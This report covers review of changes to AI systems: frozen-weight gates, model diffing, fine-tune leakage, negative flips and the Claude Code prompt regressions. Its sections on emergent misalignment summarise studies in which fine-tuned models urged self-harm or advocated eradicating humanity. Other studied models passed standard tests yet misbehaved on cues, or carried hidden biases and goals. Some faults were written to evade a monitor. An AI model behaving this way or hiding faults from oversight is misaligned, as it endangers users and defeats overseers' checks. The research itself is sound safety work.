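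The remaining contrast between code and language models mostly concerns that second requirement. An engineer who finds a hidden dependency in code can usually remove it for good, as Knight Capital could have done by deleting the old function. Compilers and linkers can also find code dependencies by static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Sculley and colleagues found such tools far less common for data dependencies, and no comparable tool lists which of a language model's answers depend on which weights. The sharing of weights is also not a mistake that someone could fix, because a model can handle questions it has never seen largely by reusing what it learned from others.

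A company can separate some parts of its system itself. The retailer could run one model for returns and another for everything else, if its customers' questions divided that neatly. Sculley and colleagues suggest separate models for such cases, but warn that combining their predictions entangles them in a new way, because improving one model can make the whole less accurate if the remaining errors then coincide more often. The difference from well-organised code is therefore one of degree, but it is large enough to change what a reviewer should assume. Unexpected effects elsewhere are exceptions in such code, whereas a reviewer should expect a change to shared weights to have some effect elsewhere and should measure it.

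### Freezing the weights

One response is to allow changes only to the parts that people can read. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, proposes this for AI agents that process credit applications and adapt themselves when the rules change. "Harness" means roughly what this report calls scaffolding. An agent may rewrite its instructions, its tool-calling logic and the arrangement of its small, named units of behaviour, but it may not change the model's weights. Akhtyamov argues that a financial supervisor expects every change to have a cause, a test, an approver and a way to undo it, and that weights "cannot be diffed into named changes".

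Every edit has to pass an admission gate, which compares the current version with the candidate on past cases whose correct answers are known. Let b be the number of cases that the candidate puts right, c the number that it newly gets wrong, and n the number in which that kind of error was possible. The improvement is

g = (b − c)/n

The gate admits the candidate only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for g lies above zero and the candidate gets wrong no more than 0.5 per cent of the cases that the current version gets right. It logs each decision before anything goes live. Each log entry includes a hash of the one before, so removing or reordering entries leaves a detectable break.

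Akhtyamov tested the gate on simulated streams of 23,000 alerts about company owners whose names appear on watch-lists. The initial rule was to flag certain kinds of owner with a stake of at least 25 per cent. Partway through, a supervisor reinterpreted the rule, for example by raising the threshold, and the old version then flagged too many people. The test covered three kinds of reinterpretation at three levels of severity, with ten runs of each combination, or 90 runs in all.

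In one run, a candidate edit stopped treating formal designations, the first category of alert, as grounds for a flag. It removed 287 false alarms and added 4 among 4,561 cases, so g was 283/4,561, or 6.2 per cent, with an interval from 5.5 to 6.9 per cent. The edit passed the first condition, but it also got wrong 864 of the 6,696 cases that the current version had right, or 12.9 per cent, and the gate rejected it.

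Over all 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 candidates, and none of those admitted increased errors on unseen cases. When Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a simple check for fewer visible errors, the check admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, the agent ended up missing more than a tenth of the cases it should have flagged. Staff in the simulation review every flag but only 5 per cent of the cases the agent clears, so an agent that stops flagging people appears to improve. The invented retailer could make the same mistake if it judged its agent only by conversations that reach staff.

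The gate also rejected good changes. When it used answers based on the old rule, it rejected all 8,490 candidates, including the exactly correct one 470 times. Someone therefore has to write the new interpretation as a precise rule before the agent can adapt to it. In the hardest setting, the 0.5 per cent tolerance blocked the right repair in five of ten runs, while a 1 per cent tolerance allowed it in all ten.

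These experiments contain no language model, so they support the gate more than the claim about language models. A fixed rule with a 2 per cent random error rate stands in for the agent, a random search through a list of possible edits stands in for whatever proposes changes, and the correct repair is always available. The unseen cases came from the same stream under the same rule, so Akhtyamov calls the finding of no harmful admissions a weak test. The simulation also changes one unit of behaviour at a time, which leaves combinations untested. The log makes a change auditable but does not make the behaviour reproducible, because, as Akhtyamov concedes, an identical harness can behave differently on a hosted model if the supplier updates the model, the settings drift, a tool returns different data or the retrieved documents change.

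Freezing the weights makes diffs readable and rollback simple. The retailer could meet request B by putting the 30-day period in its help pages and prompt and dropping the fine-tune, but the agent then couldn't learn anything that instructions and existing tools can't express. The effects of an edit still aren't confined to the behavior it targets, because the model interprets every new instruction with all its weights. For example, anyone could read the rejected edit about designations, and it might have appealed to a reviewer worried about false alarms, but a test on thousands of past cases revealed its fault.

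### Making weight changes readable

The other response is model diffing, which compares a model before and after training to find what it learned. Many of its methods use activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave an original model and its fine-tuned version 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tune. They subtracted one model's activations from the other's at each of the first five tokens and averaged the results. They translated the average difference into words and also added it back to the fine-tuned model to exaggerate whatever the training had taught. An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 91 per cent of 33 test models. The best agent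 that could only chat with the models managed 39 per cent, with 50 questions.

The test models were unusually easy cases, however, because each had learned something very narrow, such as false facts about baking cakes. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text during training, no agent's average grade rose above 2 out of 5. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

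Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got further with such mixtures by comparing the models' outputs. For each possible next token v after a text x, they calculated

Δ(v, x) = fine-tuned model's score − original model's score

and counted which tokens most often had the largest increases. This found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture they tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data. On models with planted biases, it turned up words related to about a third of them. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) also works from output probabilities, and its method recovered exact names and numbers from facts that researchers had implanted.

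A crosscoder is meant to list the internal features of the original and fine-tuned models by learning a shared dictionary of concepts, with one direction per model for each concept. A concept whose direction is strong only in the fine-tuned model appears to be new. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that the pressure to use few concepts at once can shrink the original model's direction to zero even when that model uses the concept. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues found in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) that standard crosscoders can also miss the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. Their modified version recovered features that influenced the trained behaviour in ten test models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends treating any apparently new feature as a hypothesis to check.

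No method has yet proved reliable on its own. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same models, and each method missed some planted behaviours. They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, which showed that some apparent detections were false.

Most of this work is about finding out what a fine-tune was for, which the retailer's reviewers already know from the form for request B. They need to know what else it changed, and comparing answers may help more. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' answers to 1,000 real users' prompts and had a third model summarise the recurring differences. This worked about as well as a method based on internal features of a separate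 "reader" model. Both methods found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, including a rise in the share of answers with tables from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. Comparing answers needs only API access, so a customer could do it with a supplier's closed model.

Review by diff can't find a change that the prompts don't bring out. In one test of two methods, a fine-tuned model had learned to assume that its user was female, and both methods missed this because the assumption never appeared openly in the answers. They did detect that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, a side effect a reviewer would want to know about.

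Some researchers instead train models to describe their own changes. Goel and colleagues made thousands of small fine-tunes with known hidden topics and used them to train an extra LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model name its topic. On new examples, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.38 for a method that asked the model 20 ordinary questions. But an adapter trained to name hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news that a model had learned, as was an adapter trained on news summaries for naming hidden topics.

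In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on a wider range of behaviours. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden faults, an investigating agent using the adapter succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. In a model with 52 known biases, the adapter revealed 16 but never the goal behind them. It also had a high rate of false positives, often reporting behaviours from its training examples that the model didn't have.

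Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied the problem closest to the reviewer's in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 fine-tunes published by other people, most of them presumably made for ordinary purposes, and used 1,523 prompts to measure whether each had made its model safer or riskier in 13 categories, such as fraud or privacy. They then trained adapters to report these shifts. For new fine-tunes in categories from the adapter's training, the best version reported the correct direction 72.6 per cent of the time on one base model and 60.6 per cent on another. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 64.6 and 53.7 per cent, respectively.

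On new fine-tunes in new categories, the adapter scored 56.3 per cent for the first model and 51.9 per cent for the second, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 48.4 and 51.0 per cent. The adapter was therefore hardly better than guessing on the second model, and nobody will have trained it to report a side effect they did not foresee. A reviewer of request B would learn more by running the safety prompts on the old and new versions and comparing the answers, which is how Yoshida and colleagues established the correct answers.

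## Fine-tunes: whether an update stays within its declared scope

Comparing the old and new models' answers shows where a fine-tune changed behaviour, if the questions include subjects it was not meant to affect. Usama and Qadir (2026) made this comparison for 256 trained variants in *Where Did the Update Go?*. Before training, the developer commits to a declared scope, the set of inputs on which the update should change behaviour. Leakage is the share of out-of-scope decisions that the update changes.

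### Measuring leakage

The developer has to fix the scope before training, because a scope drawn afterwards around whatever had changed would always have zero leakage. Usama and Qadir wrote each scope as a rule, such as "medical questions", and logged a hash of it before training began. They also reported how much of the traffic each scope covered, because a scope that covers every input has zero leakage too.

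The test traffic was 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news. A model's decision was the option letter it gave the highest probability. Counting changed decisions only requires comparing two models' decisions, so a company can do it with customer questions that have no answer key. The models came from three families and had 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Most experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

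Usama and Qadir tested four LoRA updates of the kind a business might request. One trained a model on 2,000 medical questions and another on 2,000 legal questions. The third taught it a company rule that news about science and technology belongs under "business", and the fourth replaced 400 facts with invented ones. They also ran each original model twice, grouping the requests differently on the chip. Rounding alone changed 0.7 per cent of Qwen's decisions and just under 1 per cent of Llama's, so differences smaller than these can't be attributed to an update.

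Out of every 1,000 questions, 184 were medical, and the medical update changed about 41 of Qwen's decisions on those. It also changed about 81 of the 816 decisions outside its declared scope (9.9 per cent), so only about a third of all the changes were within that scope.

This was hard to see in the accuracy figures. Accuracy outside the scope rose by 1.1 points, or about nine more correct answers out of 816. The published percentages imply that about 36 wrong answers became right, 27 right answers became wrong, and 18 wrong answers changed to different wrong answers. A team that looked only at the total would have seen a slight improvement. Inside the scope, accuracy rose by 2.2 points, or about four more correct answers.

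The legal update behaved similarly, and both leaked more in Llama, at nearly 16 per cent. Ten published third-party fine-tunes changed between 6 and 14 per cent of decisions, while accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points. One of them, an adaptation to Russian, changed 14 per cent of decisions on questions in English. Larger models leaked only a little less, and the medical update still leaked about 7 per cent in a model with 72 billion weights. The exception was reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems, which leaked 2 per cent or less in the two main models. Those models could already solve most of the problems, so they had little left to learn.

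### The update that learned to answer C

The news update's rule required Qwen to file science and technology articles under "business", and Qwen did so for 83 per cent of them. But the update also changed 21.8 per cent of Qwen's decisions on other articles, and its accuracy on them fell by 10.5 points.

The training articles had always listed the options in the same order, with "business" as C and "science and technology" as D. Of the decisions that changed outside the scope, 82 to 84 per cent moved to C and none moved to D. The model had learned a rule about letters, which it applied to questions about law and medicine as well as news. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options in each training example, the intended change remained and accuracy no longer suffered. Leakage fell to 7.9 per cent in Qwen and from 30.5 to 11.4 per cent in Llama, still more than ten times what rounding causes.

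The update with invented facts failed in a similar way. The old model treated every correct answer in the training data as false, so the new model learned to avoid the old model's answer to any question. The update changed 98 per cent of Qwen's decisions outside the scope and cut accuracy there to 7.6 per cent, below the 28.6 per cent expected from guessing. Adding 400 true facts to the training data reduced leakage to 12.1 per cent.

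A reviewer could have caught either fault by looking for accidental similarities among the training examples, but not from the update's stated purpose.

### What predicts leakage

The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the old model gives the options probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the new model gives them q₁, q₂ and so on, then

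KL = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

The divergence is zero if the update leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Usama and Qadir show that a decision can change only if the divergence is at least g²/2, where g is the gap between the old model's two highest probabilities. If those probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent, g is 0.2 and a divergence of 0.02 may be enough. If they are 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence must be at least 0.32. An update with a small divergence therefore mostly changes decisions that were already close. The medical and legal updates changed more than half of the near-ties but fewer than one in 200 of the decisions with the widest margins.

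Across the 256 variants, leakage and average divergence on out-of-scope questions had a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that both put the variants in the same order. The correlation is partly due to both figures coming from the same answers to the same questions. This is useful because a developer can measure divergence on a separate set of questions during training, before any formal audit. Measured that way, divergence still had a correlation of 0.92 with leakage.

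An update's stated scope barely predicted which decisions would change. Usama and Qadir had a model judge how well each question fitted that scope, and they also measured how closely each question resembled the training examples. They then calculated how often each score ranked a changed decision above an unchanged one. The rate was 42 to 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the medical and legal updates, ranking by how close the old model's decision was to a tie raised the rate to 86 to 91 per cent. Near-ties occur in every subject, so a medical update also overturns legal decisions that were close.

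A short trial run with a quarter of the training steps also forecast the leakage well for most updates, but forecasting leakage doesn't reduce it. The developer would have had to widen the declared scope to 19 to 40 per cent of all traffic to keep leakage to 5 per cent.

### Anchoring to the old model's decisions

The usual ways of making an update gentler mostly failed. The table shows Qwen's gain inside the scope in percentage points and its leakage in per cent.

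| Method | Medical: gain | Medical: leakage | News rule: gain | News rule: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 2.2 | 9.9 | 82.7 | 21.8 |
| Best of nine learning rates and lengths of training | 0.6 | 4.2 | 81.5 | 12.1 |
| LoRA update added at a quarter of its strength | 2.5 | 4.8 | 35.8 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 of the old model's own answers mixed in | 2.3 | 6.5 | 83.9 | 6.6 |
| Divergence penalty on general chat text | 1.9 | 8.4 | 83.9 | 19.8 |
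| Anchoring, β = 1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 | 1.6 |
| Anchoring, β = 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 82.3 | 1.1 |

Another method penalised divergence from the old model on the training questions themselves. Leakage was low with a strong penalty, but the model hardly learned the news rule, because the penalty applied to the same questions on which the developer wanted its answers to change.

Anchoring applies the penalty to other questions. At each step of training, the developer takes a batch of questions in the format that the deployed model will meet and compares the two models' probabilities. The quantity that training tries to reduce becomes

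task error + β × average KL(old model, new model) on the anchor questions

where β sets how much the second term counts. The anchor questions need no correct answers, because the old model's own probabilities are the target. Usama and Qadir point out that similar terms have a long history in machine learning. What they add is evidence that this one controls leakage.

The format of the anchor questions mattered more than their subject. Multiple-choice questions from unrelated sources worked nearly as well as questions from the pool, while general chat text didn't work. Training also has to be slow enough for the divergence to become small. At the normal learning rate, Mistral-7B still leaked about 10 per cent even with anchoring. Part of the improvement for the news rule came only from repairing the fault with the letters, so the version with shuffled options is a fairer baseline. Against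 that baseline, anchoring cut Qwen's leakage from 7.9 to 1.8 per cent.

Anchoring can reduce the gain from an update. On a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, the plain update raised Qwen's score by 2.8 points, while the anchored updates raised it by only 1.5 to 2.2. Llama's gain was smaller, but anchoring did not reduce it. Anchoring also preserves the old model's mistakes outside the scope, including many that the plain medical update happened to correct.

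With anchoring, the medical, legal and news updates all passed a statistical test that leakage was below 5 per cent in both main models, and none of the plain versions did. Average leakage can be low even when leakage on related questions is high. In Qwen, the anchored update with invented facts leaked only 5.3 per cent overall, but it changed 89 per cent of decisions about other people and places when the question concerned the same kind of fact. Leakage also accumulates across updates. After all four in sequence, 19 per cent of Qwen's decisions outside every declared scope differed from the original model's, compared with 4.3 per cent when each update was anchored to the one before.

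### Why no update passed on open-ended chat

A customer-service agent writes replies rather than answering multiple-choice questions. Usama and Qadir therefore used 2,000 opening messages from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and had a larger model judge whether the old and new replies to each message had substantially the same content.

Regrouping the requests alone changed the content of 21 per cent of replies from the unaltered Qwen and 11 per cent from the unaltered Llama, because small rounding differences grow over a long reply. Plain updates changed 40 to 51 per cent of replies, and anchored ones 23 to 36 per cent. A test that required leakage below 5 or even 10 per cent would fail the original model compared with itself, so no update could pass. The figures also depend on a judge, and Usama and Qadir didn't measure its error rate against human judgements.

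Part of the difficulty comes from comparing whole replies. When the models wrote out their answers to the multiple-choice questions and only the chosen option counted, anchored updates changed just 1.6 to 3.4 per cent of the choices. A company can similarly record a few definite decisions in each chat reply, such as whether the agent offered a refund.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Leakage counts a new opinion of a film and a dangerous piece of advice as one changed decision each. Some fine-tunes have produced a lot of dangerous advice. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o solely to write code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity.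 This is called emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models trained on secure code didn't behave this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the prompt presented it as teaching material. The flawed code therefore can't be the whole cause.

Later work has reproduced the effect with other models and data, at very different rates. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) measured 5.9 per cent after training on unusual aesthetic tastes and 4.5 per cent after training on scatological ones. Those data are harmless, yet the rates are close to the 4 per cent that another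 group had found for deliberately bad code. Perhaps harmless but odd data can cause the effect, or the usual eight-question test registers some misalignment after almost any strange fine-tune. Gupta and colleagues also found that the rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

Domingues and colleagues built a larger test to settle such questions. They trained eight open models on each of 13 data sets and scored eight kinds of misconduct, including deception and discrimination, on 3,202 items, leaving out items on the subject of the training. If r is the rate of misconduct before training and r′ the rate after it, their measure is

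shift = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

so a rise from 60 to 77 per cent is a shift of 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. It was near zero for control models trained on the same prompts with good answers, which is strong evidence that the bad answers were responsible. The ranking of the models is less certain. Each combination had only one training run, and Ministral also became less capable, so some of its bad answers may be plain errors. Qwen3.8's unusual design may simply have given LoRA less to work on.

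The larger test also found changes that the original eight questions missed. On average, models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on those questions, but their discrimination rose by 0.18 on the new scale. A clean result on a short list of general questions is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tune is safe.

### Disputes about the cause

One explanation is that the model already contains something like a "misaligned persona", which bad examples strengthen. A related idea, which *Follow the Gradient* attributes to earlier work, is that general misconduct is easier and more stable to learn than misconduct in one subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide some support. They tried different learning schedules and found none that both fitted the narrow data equally well and left the model better behaved elsewhere.

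Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. The closer a prompt was, the worse the answer after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The same content produced about half as much misalignment when it looked like computer code instead of advice. The correlation comes from the best layer of each model, which inflates it, but many other layers gave similar results.

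This does not necessarily contradict Usama and Qadir's finding that resemblance to the training data was a useless predictor. They counted changed decisions of any kind, while Li and colleagues scored harmfulness and measured resemblance inside the model itself. Harmful behavior may spread to similar prompts, while small shifts in the model may change close decisions on any prompt. This is only a guess, because the two groups studied different updates.

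Researchers also disagree about how easily further training fixes the problem. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice. Forty good examples seemed to repair the model, and it then resisted another round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues evened out the lengths, bad advice could misalign the repaired model again.

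A fix for misalignment can also be incomplete even when it appears to work. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three common precautions: diluting bad data with good data, training on good answers afterwards, and inoculation prompting, in which training prompts openly request the bad behaviour so that the model won't adopt it in general. All three could produce a model that passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. A more direct method is to add a KL penalty during training, which *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists among recent attempts to prevent broad misalignment. Anchoring uses the same kind of penalty, but Usama and Qadir didn't test it against emergent misalignment.

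Reading the training data beforehand helps less than a reviewer might hope. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues asked leading AI models to predict from samples of the data whether a fine-tune would increase a given fault, such as deception. When one case where the fault increased was compared with one where it didn't, the models gave the first a higher forecast 48 to 65 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. A method that combined a thorough reading of the data with how often each fault had appeared in earlier fine-tunes reached 80 per cent. Many of the data sets contained faults that Chen and colleagues had written to get past an automatic monitor, so accidental faults in a company's data may be easier to spot.

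### Loss of refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's trained refusal of harmful requests even when nothing in the data is harmful. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on school maths problems made two models substantially less safe, though less so than training on harmful data. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found only a modest effect from ordinary harmless data. The effect could be far larger when the training taught a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse, because the model could also become more willing to answer harmful ones.

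The highest figure comes from models that take speech as input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that compliance with unsafe requests rose from single digits to as much as 87 per cent, but only with harmless recordings that the researchers had specially selected. At the other extreme, when Usama and Qadir gave 720 unsafe prompts to their medical models, the update changed about 2 per cent of the decisions on whether to refuse, in both directions. Rerunning the original model changed up to 1 per cent. The damage therefore depends heavily on the data and the model, and a company can't assume that the effect of its own fine-tune will be mild.

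*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the loss of refusals to a disturbance in the part of the model that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. If that is right, the model may still recognise harmful requests, which would explain why refusals can be recovered.

Refusal tests don't replace tests for emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues gave their misaligned models a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong sign of misalignment. The models gave bad answers mostly to harmless questions.

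### Regressions behind a better average

An update can also make a model better on average but worse for particular users. SuperNova-Lite, one of the published fine-tunes that Usama and Qadir examined, was 1.4 points more accurate than the Llama model it came from. In 1,000 questions, it corrected 40 of the Llama model's wrong answers but got 26 questions wrong that the Llama model had got right. Researchers call these 26 cases negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) measures negative flips as a share of the answers the old model got right, so if the old model had 700 right, the negative flip rate would be 26/700, or 3.7 per cent. According to the paper, no single signal reliably predicts which answers will regress.

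The 26 new errors can matter more than the 40 corrections because customers and staff have learned to rely on answers that used to be right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that any regression may also disrupt other software that uses the model's output.

Several methods reduce negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes training the new model to imitate the old one, combining several models, and capping the negative flip rate during training. Another approach runs the old model alongside the new one and chooses between their answers each time, which takes more compute. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* keeps wide margins around the categories the old model knew, but the new model may learn new categories less well. *RAGFlip* (2026) mentions interpolation, which sets the weights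 between their old and new values. Usama and Qadir tried this by adding the LoRA update at a quarter of its strength, but it lost more than half of the news rule.

A reviewer needs both the number of negative flips and the amount of leakage. Counting negative flips requires knowing the correct answers, and the count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Leakage can be measured without knowing the correct answers, but it includes improvements as well as damage.

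### What request B must contain

To fine-tune the model on the invented retailer's 30-day return period, the machine-learning team has to fill in a form covering the training data, the training recipe, the declared scope and the tests outside that scope.

The team should provide the exact training data file, with a hash and a note of where the examples came from. Reviewers should look for accidental patterns as well as wrong answers. If every reply that mentions a length of time says "30 days", the agent may start to give that figure for deliveries and guarantees too. Adding examples with a five-day delivery and a two-year guarantee would remove that pattern. The team should also mark any example that answers a question the current agent refuses.

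The recipe lists the base model, the file from which training starts, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the random seed and any anchor questions. It should also give the computing power used, since some legal duties depend on it. Even a complete recipe doesn't determine the result. Two runs of the news update in Qwen that differed only in their seed had leakage rates of 21.8 and 16.3 per cent. The board should therefore approve one trained file, identified by its hash, and require new tests if the team repeats the training.

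The declared scope might be "chats in which the customer asks whether, how or by when an item can be returned". Before training, the team has to decide whether this includes exchanges, faulty goods and orders placed under the old policy. It also needs a reliable way to identify the chats that fit the rule. The automatic judge that Usama and Qadir used recognised only 63 to 77 per cent of in-scope questions, so staff should check a sample by hand. The form should then give the hash of the rule and the share of all chats that the rule covers.

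For the tests outside the scope, the team can run past chats through both versions and record definite decisions, such as whether the agent passes on a safety warning or hands the customer to staff. It should also run the old version twice to see how much these decisions vary by chance. Results for chats about allergies and faulty heaters should be reported separately. Where staff know the right answer, the team should count negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

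The safety tests need to include harmful requests, to check that the model refuses them, and harmless questions, to check for misconduct. Some of the harmless questions should resemble the training chats, because Li and colleagues found the worst answers there. The form should list all these tests before training starts, along with the results that would make the retailer reject the update.

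## System-prompt edits and changes to default settings

Request A adds one line to the invented retailer's system prompt, and a reviewer can read the whole diff in a few seconds. In April 2026 Anthropic added a similar line to Claude Code, its programming tool. The line told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic withdrew it four days later because it had made the model worse at programming. A reviewer might have suspected that risk from the wording, but couldn't have told from it whether the model would get worse or by how much.

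### Three changes to Claude Code

The length limit was the last of three changes that caused several weeks of complaints about Claude Code, as Anthropic explained in its April report.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because Opus 4.6 sometimes worked for so long at high effort that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the loss worth accepting. It explained the change to users in a dialog box, but they soon reported that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting easier to see and change, yet most users stayed at medium. On 7 April it reversed the decision. The default is now "xhigh" for Opus 4.7 and high for the other models. Most users keep a default setting even when they are free to change it, and the retailer's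 customers would not be able to change theirs.

On 26 March Anthropic changed Claude Code to make old sessions cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each edit. The change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn of that session too. This left the model with hardly any record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits sooner, because the system could no longer reuse text it had already processed.

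This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One, on message queues, ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

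Anthropic later retested its automated reviewer on the faulty code. With access to the other relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not when it ran on the older Opus 4.6. The company is now letting the reviewer read more of its code. But the retest is only slight evidence that automated review will catch the next fault of this kind, because it covered a single bug that engineers already knew about and Anthropic didn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

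Anthropic added the length limit to the system prompt on 16 April, alongside Opus 4.7, because that model tends to write at length. The limit also reached users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

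Anthropic hasn't said how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks each one contained. With enough evaluations, one will show a 3 per cent drop by chance, and only a large test can rule that out. Two models showed a similar drop, which makes chance less likely, but the models are closely related and presumably answered the same questions.

Complaints about all three changes arrived together. Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a general decline, which neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced at first. Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the diagnosis possible. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who had no part in Anthropic's investigation, of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that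 Claude had shifted from reading code before changing it to editing straight away. Her method compared logs from before and after the shift and needed no reference answers, so the retailer could check its agent's behavior in the same way.

Anthropic has since tightened its rules for prompt edits. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model separately for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and engineers test what each line contributes. An instruction written for one model should reach only that model. Any change that might make the model less capable also gets a trial period and a gradual release. More staff will use the public version of Claude Code, since many had been using test versions. The company has also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It didn't promise to announce prompt changes, as one commenter quoted by InfoQ wanted because Anthropic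 had published benchmark scores obtained with an older prompt.

### Removing lines one at a time

The technique that exposed the length limit is line ablation. An engineer removes one line from the prompt, runs the tests again and compares the scores. If S(P) is the score with the full prompt P, the effect of line i is

effect of i = S(P) − S(P without i)

A negative effect means that the model does better without the line.

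The method works well if the effects of different lines add up, but lines can also interact. Suppose the retailer's prompt contains line X, "Limit every answer to three sentences," and line Y, "Don't repeat what the help pages say." The table gives invented figures for how many of 100 customers with a faulty heater receive the safety warning. In one case, either line alone makes the agent leave out the warning, while in the other, the agent leaves it out only when both lines are present.

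| Lines in the prompt | Either line is enough | Both lines are needed |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 60 | 60 |
| X only | 60 | 95 |
| Y only | 60 | 95 |
| Neither | 95 | 95 |

When either line is enough to cause the drop, removing only X or only Y changes nothing, so the engineer concludes that both are harmless. The score returns to 95 only when both are removed. When both lines are needed to cause the drop, removing either one restores the score, so ablation attributes the whole loss of 35 to each line and doesn't reveal that they act as a pair. A team that had tested X in a prompt without Y would have seen no problem. Anthropic's length limit may have been a case like this, because the company says it hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes", which the report doesn't list.

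The size of the interaction is

S(X and Y) − S(X only) − S(Y only) + S(neither)

It is 35 when either line is enough and −35 when both are needed. It would be zero if the two effects added up.

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, found an interaction between parts of a real prompt. Their model reviews reports from a website security scanner and tries to discard the false alarms. The prompt has five removable parts, including a guide to the page layout, advice on where to look for evidence and a warning about misleading text. The model discarded 47.6 per cent of the false alarms with the full prompt and 52.4 per cent without the page guide, so the guide seemed to do harm. But when they removed the guide, the advice and the warning together, the figure fell to 33.3 per cent. They recommend removing parts jointly as a standard check. The percentages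 are consistent with a test of only 21 false alarms, of which the model discarded 10, 11 and 7 respectively. The apparent harm from the guide would then rest on one alarm, and the joint effect on three.

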